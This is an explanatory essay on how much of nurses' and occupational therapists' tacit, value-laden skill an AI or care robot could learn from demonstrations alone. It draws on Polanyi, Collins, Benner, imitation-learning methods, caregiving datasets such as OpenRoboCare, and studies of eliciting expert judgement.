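# What AI can and cannot learn about good care from demonstrations alone

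## What is skilled care, and what does it mean for AI to learn it from demonstrations?

Nurses and occupational therapists help people recover from illness or injury, live with disability and die with dignity. Skilled practitioners cannot fully explain much of what they do. Imitation learning methods train an artificial intelligence (AI) system to act as a human demonstrator does. Roboticists use these methods to teach machines to handle objects. The first stage of training a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, works in much the same way on written text. How far a system could learn good care by copying good carers depends on how much of their skill is captured in a record of their work.

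In a hypothetical case, a woman recovering from a stroke is trying to get her weak arm into the sleeve of a cardigan and has missed the opening twice. An occupational therapist stands next to her and does nothing for forty seconds. The therapist may be treating her, since practice at dressing is part of the therapy. She may be showing respect, because the woman told her yesterday that she hates being dressed by other people. She may be distracted because she is late for her next patient. Or she may have stopped bothering. A video would look much the same in each case. A system that learned from it to stand still while people struggle with sleeves would be copying good care in the first two cases and bad care in the last two, and it could not tell the difference.

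### What nurses and occupational therapists do

The International Council of Nurses, a federation of national nursing associations, sets out its current definitions in *Renewing the Definitions of 'Nursing' and 'a Nurse'* (2025). The definitions ground nursing in scientific knowledge, technical capability, ethical standards and "therapeutic relationships", which depend on listening to patients and understanding them. The experts who drafted the text agreed fairly readily on what a nurse is but had more trouble defining nursing. They did agree that the definition of nursing should reflect its art and spirit as well as its science. They also preferred "evidence-informed" to the more common "evidence-based", because it leaves room for a patient's choices and beliefs. In the explanatory notes, compassion includes a strong motivation to help, a commitment "to care for and about" people.

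Occupational therapists work on "occupations", by which they mean any activities that matter in a person's life, from washing to paid work. The World Federation of Occupational Therapists' *Updated definition of occupational therapy* (2025) covers "meaningful occupations that people want, need, or are expected to do". These wants, needs and expectations can conflict. The woman with the cardigan may want help, need practice, and have a husband at home who expects her to manage by herself. The therapist has to reason about her arm and her life at the same time, and find something to do that respects all of this.

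Skills of this sort are value-laden, meaning that using them well depends on understanding what is good for the person served, or what matters to that person. Guiding a limp arm through a sleeve is partly a motor skill, which one could judge by speed and by whether it hurts, but knowing whether to guide it at all is value-laden. *Practical knowledge of experienced nurses in critical care* (Acebedo-Urdiales, Medina-Noya and Ferré-Grau, 2014) reports interviews with 13 intensive-care nurses in Catalonia, found by asking colleagues who they would want looking after a close relative. One nurse, with 29 years' experience, goes along with patients who hallucinate. If they see flies, she offers to fetch the fly spray and shut the door, and she hardly ever has to sedate anyone. Another nurse, whose injured patients wake up with a breathing tube and think they are dreaming, patiently repeats the truth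 until they take it in. Both nurses are calming frightened people, and each has seen what will do the particular person good. A learner who copied "agree with what the patient sees" from the first nurse would harm the second nurse's patients.

Medical facts alone do not settle such questions. In *Nursing knowledge*, Thornton, Crepaz-Keay and colleagues describe a 29-year-old woman who wants a second child and whose bipolar disorder is well controlled by a drug that can damage a foetus. She is also at risk of psychosis after the birth and, if it happens, wants to be treated at home, against usual best practice. Research can estimate the risks, but no trial can show how much weight her wishes should carry against them, and there is no general formula for when a patient's autonomy outranks her welfare. Some philosophers hold that values are subjective and that the nurse can only follow a fair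 process of deliberation. Others, including Thornton, hold that value judgements can be true even though no rule generates them. On either view, the nurse needs to be sensitive to something besides the biology, so the skill is value-laden.

### Tacit knowledge

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, gave the idea that people have skills they cannot put into words its modern form. He started from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell", and called such knowledge tacit. Most people can pick out a familiar face from a crowd of thousands, ride a bicycle, or find their own raincoat among twenty others, but cannot explain how. Thornton and colleagues apply this idea to diagnosis. In their account, a manual can list the symptoms of depression, but even a thorough description always leaves a gap between the text and how a symptom appears in a particular patient at a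 particular time. Practitioners close that gap with a practised skill of recognition.

Scholars have never settled on one definition of tacit knowledge. *Uncovering Tacit Knowledge* (Kothari, Bickford and colleagues, 2011) follows a tradition in management research which holds that people can partly articulate what they know, for instance through stories and metaphors. But Tsoukas (2002) argues that nobody can capture tacit knowledge or convert it into something else, because it appears only in what people do. This view is more pessimistic, but it is partly encouraging for AI that learns by copying, because if the knowledge appears only in action, a record of action is the right place to look for it.

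There is some evidence that tacit knowledge makes a difference in nursing. Kothari and colleagues describe a study in which nurses responded to hypothetical emergencies. Those who succeeded used about as much explicit knowledge as those who failed, but the two groups differed markedly in the tacit knowledge they used.

"Tacit" covers several different things, however, and the sociologist Harry Collins has done most to pull them apart. In the early 1970s he studied how scientists learned to build a new type of laser, and found that it was more like learning a language than like collecting pieces of information. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, distinguishes three kinds:

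- **Relational** tacit knowledge is unspoken for no deep reason. Someone is keeping a secret, or it has not occurred to the expert that the learner needs telling. One sentence could pass it on.
- **Somatic** tacit knowledge belongs to the body, like balance on a bicycle. The rider cannot describe it, though science could in principle.
- **Collective** tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people get it by living in one. Collins thinks nobody can make it explicit "as far as we can foresee".

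His example of the collective kind is a master baker. A machine can take over much of the baking, but people who know what others will accept must still judge how far a loaf can depart from the ideal. He also insists that the three kinds usually occur together and feel alike to the person who has them. The therapist's forty seconds could involve all three. Knowing what the woman said yesterday about being dressed is relational. Knowing how firmly to support her elbow without making the movement for her is somatic. Knowing how long to let a grown woman struggle in front of other patients before it becomes humiliating is collective, and the answer may differ between countries or generations.

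Collins's pessimism about the collective kind is explicitly provisional, since he allows that someone may one day explain the social and claims only that small steps from present knowledge will not produce that explanation. He was also writing in the early 2010s, before language models had learned from the writings of whole societies. His classification cannot settle in advance how much collective knowledge such models have absorbed, so that has to be tested by experiment.

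### Benner's five stages

Patricia Benner, an American nurse and researcher, described how nurses acquire the kind of skill that Polanyi and Collins describe. She adopted a model that the brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus had based on studies of chess players, air force pilots and tank crews, and she tested it on nurses over some twenty years. *Benner's Model Guiding Skill and Knowledge Acquisition of Advanced Practice Nurses* (Zumstein-Shaha, 2026) gives rough timings for the model's stages.

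| Stage | What the nurse goes by | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Rules that ignore context, under direct supervision | First two years of training |
| Advanced beginner | Guidelines, standards and general principles | Last year of training, first year in work |
| Competent | Her own planning and organisation | Second and third years in work |
| Proficient | Recognition of whole situations | Third and fourth years |
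| Expert | An immediate grasp of the situation, with care fitted to the individual | Fifth year onwards |

UAMS Health's *Benner's Stages of Clinical Competence* (2023) describes novices as needing continual verbal and physical cues and not yet able to use discretion. *From Novice to Mastery-II, The Dreyfus and Dreyfus Model of Skill Acquisition* (Benner, 2022) reproduces interviews that illustrate the later stages. An advanced beginner complains that when everything goes wrong at once, the knowledge she needs is somewhere in her notes, but she has no time to read them. She assumes that each problem has a right piece of knowledge and that her job is to find it. Competent nurses plan ahead and blame themselves for what they failed to foresee.

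At proficiency, nurses begin to combine knowledge they can state with knowledge they can't put into words. One nurse tested the gases in a patient's blood, and the doctor on duty refused to believe the poor result because he thought the patient had not changed. She could list many changes. Over three hours the patient's blood pressure had climbed from 120 to 200, and he was breathing 36 times a minute. Then she added, "There was just a look about him". Experts rely even more on knowledge they can't readily put into words. Zumstein-Shaha gives the example of Ellie, a palliative care nurse whose colleagues tell her at the start of a shift that a patient is dying but that death is not imminent. Ellie meets the patient, is convinced that death is very near and telephones the family, who arrive in time. She can talk about what she did only hours later.

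In the fullest study behind the model, *Expertise in Nursing Practice*, Benner, Tanner and Chesla spent six years studying 130 hospital nurses, most of them in critical care. The nurses met in small groups to tell stories from their recent work, and the researchers watched 48 of them on the ward. The sample included 44 nurses with at least five years' experience whom supervisors considered expert, and 26 equally experienced nurses whom they considered safe but not expert. Experience alone therefore does not make a nurse an expert, which matters to anyone choosing whose work a machine should copy. Benner reports that nurses who lacked the skill of engaging with patients and their problems did not become experts. She and her colleagues call this the skill of involvement, and describe it as knowing how close or distant to be with a patient or family in a crisis. They also found that nurses'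 ideas of a good or poor outcome shaped their clinical decisions, so clinical and ethical skill were hard to separate.

All this rests on supervisors' opinions, nurses' own accounts and what the researchers saw on the wards. These sources are good evidence of how admired nurses work and understand their work, but they do not measure how often the nurses' intuitions are right, which some critics question.

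### Two ways for a machine to learn from demonstrations

A demonstration here is a record of what a competent person perceived and did, which a learner uses as an example to copy. The learner ends up with a policy, a rule that gives an action, or the probability of each action, for every observation.

The simplest method is behavioural cloning. It treats imitation as prediction. The training data are pairs, each consisting of an observation *o* and the action *a* that the demonstrator took at that moment, and training adjusts the policy π until it gives the recorded actions the highest possible probability:

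choose π to maximise Σ log π(*a* | *o*), summed over all the recorded pairs.

Suppose the recordings contain a hundred moments that look the same to the learner, each showing a patient stuck in a sleeve. The therapist waited in eighty of them and reached for the patient's elbow in twenty. The policy that best imitates her waits with probability 0.8. The method does not require the learner to identify why she helped in those twenty. If the reason is not visible in its observations, the learner will help one patient in five at random.

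Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the purpose behind the actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a formula that scores how good each action is in each situation, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. The inverse method starts from the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. In the simplest version, which assumes that the demonstrator is acting as well as possible by her own lights, it looks for a reward *R* under which no other policy would do better than hers:

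find *R* such that E[Σ *R* | demonstrator's policy] ≥ E[Σ *R* | π] for every policy π,

where E[Σ *R*] is the total reward that a policy can expect to collect. The attraction is that a goal travels further than a habit. A learner that had correctly worked out that the therapist wants the woman to dress herself could help her with buttons or a zip, neither of which appears in any recording. The drawback is underdetermination: the same behaviour fits several different goals. A reward for the patient's independence would explain the forty seconds, but so would a reward for following her wishes, or for saving the therapist effort.

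Both methods can run on demonstrations alone, which means the learner gets only the records. Nobody explains to the learner why the demonstrator acted as they did or corrects the learner's attempts, and the person receiving care never responds to anything the learner does. The record includes the woman's sigh as she misses the sleeve, because the therapist heard it, and anything the therapist says to her in the ordinary course of care. It excludes commentary that explains the pause to the learner and a supervisor's mark for the learner's performance.

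Human trainees never learn from demonstrations alone, because they also have teachers who explain and patients who object. Thornton and colleagues argue that practitioners are entitled to rely on tacit skill, without the justification that explicit knowledge needs, because they developed it through practice, repetition and criticism. Demonstrations alone provide plenty of repetition but no criticism. In Benner's model, too, experience is not enough to move up a stage, and practitioners must also reflect on their own work. These points don't prove that a machine would need criticism or reflection, since it could in principle copy an expert's finished performance without repeating her education. But because nurses who learn on the job do more than watch, their success is poor evidence that watching is enough.

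### Stating, copying and caring

Arguments about machines and tacit skill often treat three questions as one, even though their answers can differ: whether anyone can put the skill into words, whether a learner can acquire it by copying, and whether a learner that copies it cares about the person it serves.

Polanyi thought that people could copy what they could not state. Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority* quotes him as writing that an apprentice who watches and emulates a master "unconsciously picks up the rules of the art", including rules that the master does not know he follows. Behavioural cloning does not need stated rules either, so a nurse's inability to explain what she does is no obstacle to it in principle. Information can also be easy to state but missing from the demonstrations. The woman's remark of the day before is an example, because no amount of video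 of other patients would reveal it.

Caring is also separate from skill, since a devoted husband may hurt the arm by hauling it through the sleeve, while a bored therapist with good habits may do everything right. Collins grants that machines can do things that would count as skilled in a person, but denies that they know anything, because they do not share human social life. Someone could accept both claims and still want a machine's help putting on a cardigan. But by the nursing profession's own account, compassion includes the motive, so a flawless copy with no concern for the patient would still lack something nurses regard as central to their work. Benner's finding about involvement also suggests that concern is part of how humans develop the skill, because a nurse who is not engaged with her patients stops noticing what they could teach her. Whether a copy of the mature skill would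 work without the concern that produced it is an open question.

If a system that learned from demonstrations alone gave poor care, there could be several causes, possibly at once. The system might not perceive enough. The nurse who saw "a look" about her patient could observe him in person, while the system may have only a camera angle and a chart. Better sensors would then help, but more recordings from the same camera would not. Or the system might have all the information the nurse had but lack her judgement about what matters most in a case unlike earlier ones. Thornton and colleagues borrow Kant's distinction between applying a known rule to a case and starting with only the case and having to find a concept that fits it. They consider the second kind of judgement central to nursing.

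The learner might instead lack the reasons behind what it copies. If it has matched the therapist's pause perfectly without knowing what the pause was for, it has no basis for skipping it on a morning when the woman is feverish and shivering and needs the cardigan on at once. Or it might lack responsiveness, the ability to change course as the other person reacts. One of the Catalan nurses told Acebedo-Urdiales and colleagues how she learns to lip-read patients who cannot speak because of a tube in the windpipe. Every patient mouths words differently, so she stays until she has understood, and when they give up she makes them try again. "You have to get used to me and I to you", she tells them. After a few days she knows what they want. A recording made only at that point would show her understanding the patient at a glance, but not how she learned to, which she has to do again with the next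 patient.

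## What does a recording of expert caregiving capture?

Roboticists have begun to record skilled carers at work so that machines can learn to help wash, dress and lift people by copying them. One of the most thorough collections is *OpenRoboCare* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which researchers at Cornell University built with colleagues at three other universities. In it, 21 occupational therapists each carried out 15 care tasks once, producing 315 sessions and 19.8 hours of data, or just under four minutes a session. The tasks involve bathing, toileting, dressing, grooming and moving between bed and wheelchair, which are five of the six basic "activities of daily living" that clinicians use to judge how independent a person is. Ten of the fifteen are dressing tasks. The team left out feeding, the sixth, because it calls for quite different skills and other researchers have studied it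 at length.

### The OpenRoboCare recordings

The therapists worked in a room 3.7 metres square with a hospital bed, a wheelchair and a hoist. The care recipient was a manikin, a jointed dummy of the kind that therapists use in training. The team had two of them. The male manikin was 185 cm tall and weighed 68 kg. The female was 165 cm tall and weighed only 17 kg, about as much as a four-year-old child. Each therapist worked with one or the other while the team collected five kinds of data:

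- video from three cameras that also measure distance
- touch, from a fabric skin with 44 pressure sensors on each manikin
- body position, from motion-capture cameras that followed markers on the manikin and on the therapist's hat and gloves
- gaze, from glasses that track where the therapist is looking
- action labels, which therapists added by dividing the recordings into named steps, helped by a soundtrack on which the demonstrators described aloud what they were doing

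This is far more than a video camera would capture, but it has gaps. Each touch sensor covers about 320 square centimetres, a patch some 18 cm across, so it can't distinguish a fingertip from a palm. Clothes and slings often hid the markers, so to locate the manikin's limbs, the team marked its joints by hand in some images and trained a vision model to estimate them in the rest. One widely used detector of body position scored below 0.03 on these scenes, where 1 is perfect, and reached 0.66 to 0.82 only after further training on recordings of five of the therapists.

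The dataset is also smaller than its headline figure suggests. Liang and colleagues get 31,185 samples by multiplying 5 kinds of data by 15 tasks, 21 therapists and 19.8 hours. Each therapist did each task once, so there are only 21 examples of placing a bedpan, and nobody can tell from the recordings whether a therapist's choice was a habit or a one-off.

### What the therapists did

The therapists looked at a part of the body about 2.02 seconds before touching it, and Liang and colleagues suggest that a robot should plan its next movement about that far ahead while it finishes the current one. The data clearly show this habit, which a therapist would be unlikely to mention if someone asked how she works, but they don't show what she noticed in those two seconds. If the nurse who told Benner that there was "just a look" about her patient had worn the same glasses, they would have recorded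 where she looked but not what she recognized in the patient.

The touch sensors also measured forces that few carers could state from memory. Gentle tasks such as bathing mostly involved forces of 0.1 to 2 newtons (one newton is roughly the weight of a small apple), while turning or repositioning the body could take more than 20 or 30. The therapists pressed harder on the limbs than on the torso, because limbs work as levers. They often braced the body with a whole arm, whereas robots usually handle things with a gripper at the end of the arm. These figures are useful to an engineer, but they partly reflect the set-up, because the team had told the therapists to pat the skin gently and a 17 kg adult manikin takes much less force to turn than a real adult.

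When dressing a manikin, more than 90% of the therapists put the sleeves on before the head, whether the manikin was in bed or in the wheelchair. More than 75% took a T-shirt off head first. Liang and colleagues explain that guiding an arm into a sleeve takes precision, while undressing takes less, so therapists can use the quicker method. Behavioural cloning could pick up both habits without the explanation. But the woman with the cardigan has one weak arm and dislikes other people dressing her, and the therapists didn't face that problem with a manikin.

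The therapists' technique for placing a bedpan varied with the manikin. Some rolled the manikin onto its side and slid the pan in. Others used a "bridge", bending its knees and pressing behind them, at the top of the calf, to raise the hips briefly. Therapists with the heavier manikin chose to roll it, which takes less effort. This comes close to situational judgement, because the same task led to different actions in different cases. However, the two manikins differed in sex and height as well as weight, so a learner with only the recordings could just as well conclude that rolling is the technique for male patients. Liang and colleagues could point to weight because they knew how much effort each technique takes.

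The most intricate technique they describe is the segmental roll, a way of turning someone in bed one part of the body at a time. Together with two preparations that they recommend for rolling in general, it goes as follows:

1. The therapist straightens the person's trunk on the mattress, so that the roll will not trap a limb or shift the weight unexpectedly.
2. She bends the knee on the side farther from her.
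3. She reaches across and places her hands on the far side of the body before anything moves. This is an awkward position to start from, but it gives her more control later and lets her watch for discomfort.
4. She presses on the bent knee, and the pelvis begins to turn towards her.
5. The upper body follows, then the shoulders and finally the head.

The slow turn suits people who are prone to dizziness, and it puts less strain on a therapist who is much smaller than the person she is turning. Cameras and sensors can record most of the movement, including the angle of the knee, the position of the hands and the order in which the body parts move. A robot could learn the sequence and its pace. But manikins do not get dizzy, so the dataset contains no example of a therapist stopping halfway because the person has gone pale.

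### Who gave the care and who received it

Of the 21 demonstrators Liang and colleagues call experts, 19 were final-year students and two were licensed therapists, one with more than 40 years' experience. In Benner's model of nursing, people in their last year of training are advanced beginners. Occupational therapy is a different profession, and members of the group had worked with people with strokes, spinal cord injuries and cerebral palsy. Still, most of the dataset shows how well-taught newcomers work. It is probably a good source of sound standard technique but contains little of what therapists learn only through long practice.

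An experienced therapist helped the project team draw three principles from what they had observed. Therapists prepare the person's position before they start, for instance by tilting the wheelchair back 45 degrees before lowering someone into it. They anticipate the whole movement, including where the body will end up. They also work efficiently, for example by keeping the time in the hoist short. Therapists hurry with the hoist because delay can bring on dizziness, low blood pressure or a slow heartbeat, and they smooth out clothing because a badly placed garment can cause pressure ulcers. These harms never appear in the recordings, because they can't happen to a manikin, so someone who already knew about them had to supply the reasons. A system trained on the demonstrations alone would learn only that therapists lower people from the hoist quickly.

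The clearest gap is in how therapists choose which side of the body to lift. Liang and colleagues found no significant preference for left or right and no link with the therapist's handedness, though a link would have been hard to detect with only one left-hander in the group. They add that in practice therapists also follow the recipient's preference. A manikin has no preference, so every session lacked an influence that matters in real care, and the choice of side would look close to random to a learner.

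The team had good reasons to use manikins, which made the tasks comparable and spared patients the inconvenience. Liang and colleagues also argue that manikins are a fair stand-in for people who need full assistance, such as those with quadriplegia, a loss of control over all four limbs and the trunk. That is reasonable for the mechanics of lifting a limp body, but people with quadriplegia are not passive, as two of the same researchers had helped to document three years earlier. In *SPARCS*, Madan, Jenamani and colleagues (2022) describe a man they call Morgan, who has been quadriplegic and unable to speak since a stroke at the age of 40. He turns to his carer when he wants a mouthful, and the food has to go next to his lower left molar. His spasms can throw his limbs against the bathroom wall. His partner Riley, who is short and slight, dresses him differently from Spencer, his tall and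 muscular professional carer. Morgan would like to do some things for himself, partly to take the load off Riley.

Madan and colleagues built a feeding robot around this kind of detail. A woman they call Natalia can lean forward and take food off a fork, so the robot stops just short of her mouth. When she eats with friends, she wants the fork to arrive at a fixed spot on her right so it doesn't distract from the conversation. Jose, whose neck barely moves, needs the food placed inside his mouth. The team got this information from clinical measurements and descriptions of each person, and interviewed nine occupational therapists about the steps in each person's care. Much of this information is relational knowledge in Collins's sense, like the stroke patient's remark about being dressed.

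### Recording care between people

A smaller dataset, from Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pittsburgh, has living recipients. *High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing* (Lakshmipathy, King and colleagues, 2026) describes recordings of three clinicians washing six able-bodied volunteers aged 22 to 31. The volunteers sat on a stool with 52 markers on their bodies. The clinicians used a wet wipe and wore gloves with 65 pressure pads each, and the team asked them to work as they would with a patient. The 128 recordings average about 17 seconds and total 36 minutes. They don't show washing of the hands, which were hard to track, or of the chest and pelvis, which the ethics board had restricted.

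When people sat on the stool, the data also captured their movement. The volunteers moved a great deal, both on their own and in response to the washing, and Lakshmipathy and colleagues conclude that any bathing robot for humans must cope with constant shifts of position. The researchers also found that when a clinician used both hands, most of the high pressure came from the hand that steadied the body, not the one that wiped. Written instructions for washing someone's back would probably focus on the wiping.

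Gentle touch was harder to record. When the clinicians used mild pressure, the readings were often too faint to tell from noise, and several fell below the gloves' limit of 0.04 newtons. The team advises others to use more sensitive equipment or focus on strong pressure. Focusing on strong pressure would remove the lightest touch from the training data, and light touch may be much of what a person with sore skin wants from a wash. Pressure readings were also ambiguous. A drop could mean that the hand had left the skin or had only eased off, and some apparent contacts were just the clinician's thumb gripping the wipe. Movement data helped to settle such cases, but the recordings contain only movement and pressure. If a volunteer had complained that the wipe was cold, the complaint would not have been recorded, though a flinch might have been.

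Equipment can also change the care it is meant to record. In *Learning Varying Physical Therapist-Patient Interactions for Robot-mediated Upper Limb Task-Specific Training*, Loh, Crocher and colleagues (2026) asked physiotherapy students to take turns as therapist and stroke patient, with force sensors in three rigid cuffs on the patient's shoulder and arm. The first five pairs could touch each other anywhere and mostly touched places without sensors, so the researchers had to discard their data. They told the remaining pairs to hold only the cuffs. Those students said they would rather have supported the elbow, wrist or fingertips, and Loh and colleagues accept that the rule altered the therapy significantly. The usable data therefore come only from students who could not put their hands where they wanted.

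Other datasets have different limitations. Saadatnejad, Hosseininejad and colleagues (2025), in *HHI-Assist*, tracked both bodies in 908 clips, most of them of one person helping another to sit up or stand. They explain that both matter because the helper's touch prompts the other person to tense their muscles, while the helper feels how much effort that person is making and adds enough force to support the movement. But the participants were healthy people from the researchers' own laboratory. They didn't need any experience of care, and they acted out manoeuvres the researchers had just shown them. SONAR, a dataset described in *CRAB-H* (2026), has 14 professional caregivers performing 23 nursing-home activities, but only the caregivers wore sensors. None of these datasets combines experienced carers, recipients who need the care, and measurements of both.

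Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Embodiment Meets Environment*, point out that the people who most need help from robots are the least represented in the data, because collecting it is expensive, slow and risky. The problem is partly circular, because a robot needs data from patients to become safe but should be safe before it meets them. Bettosi, Baillie and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning for Social Robot-Led Physiotherapy*, got around this by having 33 practitioners and trainees, nearly all physiotherapists or occupational therapists, play the patients of a robot exercise coach. They had almost ten years' experience on average, so they presumably acted well, but the responses in the dataset still reflect professionals' ideas of how patients respond.

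A study at the Georgia Institute of Technology will have carers teach the robot themselves. In *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment*, Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues (2026) plan to recruit nurses, therapists, doctors, relatives and friends who look after older adults, and bring them to a real house up to three times. The carers will teach household tasks to a pair of robot arms by moving the arms by hand. One group will begin with a training visit, where they try to break a task into skills and then watch videos of how an expert would do it. Both groups will then get automated feedback on their teaching and can watch the robot attempt what it has learned. On the last visit, they will choose their own tasks. The team has published the design but no results yet.

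The plan addresses two weaknesses of OpenRoboCare. The demonstrations will be recorded as robot movements, so nobody has to translate them from a human body. Carers can also see the robot fail and teach it again, so the training goes beyond demonstrations alone. But the older adult has no part in the published procedure, which involves a carer, two robot arms and household objects. The data should show what carers think a robot ought to do around the house, but will contain little about how they treat a person.

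### What robots have done with demonstrations

Liang and colleagues used OpenRoboCare to test how well software can recognise bodies and actions, not to control a robot. Most robots that have learned care tasks by imitation have practised on dummies. In *VTTB*, a robot learned bed bathing from demonstrations, using vision and touch, and performed it on a medical manikin. Idei, Miyake and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable predictive processing framework for multitask caregiving robots*, trained a neural network on 18 recordings in which an operator steered a humanoid robot as it sat up and wiped down a mannequin that was 180 cm tall and weighed 8 kg. The network performed well even when images were blurred or the robot's arms hid parts of the body, but all its tests took place in simulation. The tests measured how well it predicted sights and movements from six further recordings. Predicting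 is easier than acting, because errors can grow as a robot runs a policy learned by imitation.

Lakshmipathy and colleagues tested their bathing data on a real robot, a mechanical arm with a soft hand. It repeated a clinician's back wash on a mannequin at one-twentieth of the original speed. When it only replayed the movement, it pressed so hard that the mannequin shook. It did better when it compared the total pressure on its glove with the clinician's and adjusted as it moved, though the pressure was still distributed differently across the hand. The researchers write that the system is "not yet ready for deployment on human subjects", mainly because it assumes the body stays still.

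Loh and colleagues tested whether a model could predict the force that a student therapist would apply, given how the patient's arm was moving. They counted a prediction as good if it fell within the range of that student's own four repetitions. The model's predictions met this standard about 68% of the time in versions of a task it had seen, and 52–56% of the time in new versions. A simple look-up table, which finds the most similar recorded moment and copies its force, did slightly better than the statistical model in the familiar versions and slightly worse in the new ones. The study compared predictions only with recorded data, without having a robot apply force to anyone.

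The best evidence that a robot can learn from a therapist and then work with real patients comes from *Robotics for Occupational Therapy* (Hu, Mendonca and colleagues, 2021). In the study, one occupational therapist remotely operated a humanoid robot as it did arm exercises with six people who had had strokes. The robot and the patient moved an object together. A few tens of seconds of demonstration were enough to train the robot, which then repeated the exercises with the patients using what it had learned.

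The researchers compared two ways of learning from the same demonstrations. The conventional one stores a path through time, *x*(*t*), and pulls the patient along it. Theirs learns how hard to push as a function of where the robot's hand is and how fast it is moving:

*effort* = *f*(*position*, *velocity*).

A patient who pauses falls behind a stored path, but here the robot's effort depends on the patient's position. The patients did not know which version they were using, but they participated more actively and made larger movements with the responsive one, and the therapist found it more agreeable. Because the demonstrations included the patients' own movements, the robot could learn to respond to them rather than just repeat a routine. It still learned only a narrow skill, from one therapist and three exercises. The therapist had already decided that the exercises were worth doing and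 that these patients were fit to do them.

Developers can build a robot that touches people without having it copy caregivers. *RABBIT* (2024) describes a bed-bathing robot whose makers designed its movements themselves, drawing on caregiving practice, instead of training it on recordings. They tested it on 12 people, one of whom had severe mobility limitations.

The table compares what the two datasets of hands-on care by trained staff or students contain.

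| Aspect of care | OpenRoboCare | Bathing dataset |
|---|---|---|
| The caregiver's hand movements | Recorded | Recorded |
| Where the caregiver looks | Recorded | Absent |
| How hard the caregiver presses | Recorded, in large patches | Partly recorded: the lightest touch is lost |
| Adapting to different bodies | Partly recorded: two manikins | Partly recorded: six able-bodied young adults |
| How the recipient moves in response | Absent | Recorded |
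| What the recipient says, and signs of pain or dizziness | Absent | Absent, apart from movement |
| What the recipient prefers | Absent | Absent |
| Why the caregiver acts as she does | Partly recorded: spoken descriptions of actions, and principles that an expert helped to add later | Absent |
| What the caregiver knows of the person from earlier days | Absent | Absent |

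## Can expert judgement be recovered from what caregivers do, even when they cannot explain it?

A machine may still be able to learn judgement that experts can't put into words, though people who doubt that machines can learn to care often argue otherwise. Some experts who seem unable to explain their judgement could do so if a good interviewer questioned them. A machine that learns by copying may not need the explanation, provided that the judgement shows in what the experts decide. Researchers have tested both points on nurses, doctors and occupational therapists, often because they wanted to train novices.

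### What a good interview brings out

A nurse asked how she knows a baby is ill may answer that she just knows. In the critical decision method, which Gary Klein and colleagues described in 1989, the interviewer instead asks the expert to recall one real incident, draws up a timeline with her, and then goes back along it asking what she noticed and suspected at each point. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993) used the method with neonatal nurses and drew out signs of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, that were missing from the literature.

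Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, applied the method to necrotising enterocolitis, a disease in which part of a newborn's bowel becomes infected and dies. At the time it killed between 20% and 40% of the babies who developed it, and its early signs look much like an immature digestion. She interviewed 19 nurses from three hospitals for up to two hours each. She asked them for a case in which they had rightly suspected the disease, then for a false alarm, and then for a case they had missed. She split the incidents at each point where the nurse's view of the baby had changed, which gave 117 stretches to compare, and sorted the nurses' cues into three groups:

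- **Early signs in the gut:** a growing belly, feed left in the stomach, vomiting, visible loops of bowel, and traces of blood in the stool that only a test reveals.
- **Signs of infection:** changes in colour, activity, temperature or need for oxygen, poor circulation, more frequent pauses in breathing or slowing of the heart, and the "look of the baby".
- **Late signs in the gut:** a hard, tender or discoloured abdomen, no bowel sounds, and visible blood in the stool.

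The nurses also had rules for combining the cues. One or two early gut signs made them suspicious enough to look for more. If two or more came with signs of infection, they usually told a doctor or the nurse in charge, so that the baby's feeds could be stopped. They called a doctor at once if they saw any late sign. Nursing textbooks often listed the signs without separating early from late. The experienced nurses judged each sign against the particular baby, and checked the chart for a harmless explanation before they worried.

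A programmer could turn most of this into a few lines of code. Much of what had looked like intuition was therefore what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, which a nurse could pass on when asked the right question. However, the list names the "look of the baby" without describing it, so the interviews showed that nurses use it but not what it consists of.

Other researchers have tried to break such impressions down. Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, reviewed studies of what makes nurses worry, hoping to put the intuition into words. Sebat, Sebat and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients may not identify the need*, went back to the records of 4,581 adults at a Californian hospital for whom staff had called an emergency team. Eight things that a nurse can observe without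 equipment helped to predict who would die within 24 hours:

- jaundice
- extra oxygen
- slow return of colour to a pressed fingertip
- cold skin
- dry skin
- laboured breathing
- an altered mental state
- an ashen, blue or mottled complexion

Given one patient who died and one who survived, a model using these eight observations would identify the one who died 79% of the time, compared with 70% for a standard score based mainly on vital signs. The comparison somewhat favours the eight observations, because the researchers fitted their model to these same patients and the hospital had trained its staff to look for signs of this kind. Still, it suggests that observers can list much of what makes a patient look ill. Sebat and colleagues also cite an emergency department study in which clinicians' overall impression, formed without a checklist, did better than a vital-sign score, by 81% to 73%.

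### What experts leave out when they explain

Interviews can only recover what experts are aware of, and someone who has done a task thousands of times tends to give it little conscious attention. The psychologists Ericsson and Simon warned in 1980 that people who talk while they work reveal, at best, what they are attending to, and not necessarily how they use it. People who explain themselves afterwards forget things and make up sensible reasons. The therapists recorded for OpenRoboCare described their actions aloud as they worked, so their commentary is a better guide to what they did than to how they chose it.

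Studies of occupational therapists show both problems. Munroe (1996) accompanied 29 Scottish therapists on 83 home visits and found very little routine reasoning, for instance about handing out equipment, although she had expected plenty. The therapists' reasoning "came later – often much later", usually when she asked for it. In another 1996 study, community mental health therapists thought aloud as they read real referral letters, then gave an interview. A therapist might remark on how much attention a referrer deserved, then tell the interviewer that she treated all referrers equally.

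Kirwan and colleagues (1986) compared what 89 rheumatologists, doctors who treat joint diseases, said they did with what they did in practice. As the doctors saw patients, they recorded five pieces of information, such as morning stiffness, and the anti-inflammatory drug they prescribed. They then explained in detail, as if to medical students, how they assessed patients. The policies they described accounted for only 34% of the variation in their prescribing (R², where 100% would be a perfect match). The researchers then gave them 50 invented patients on paper. The doctors' decisions on paper closely matched their decisions in the clinic, with an R² of 88%, but their stated policies still predicted the paper decisions poorly, with an R² of 39%.

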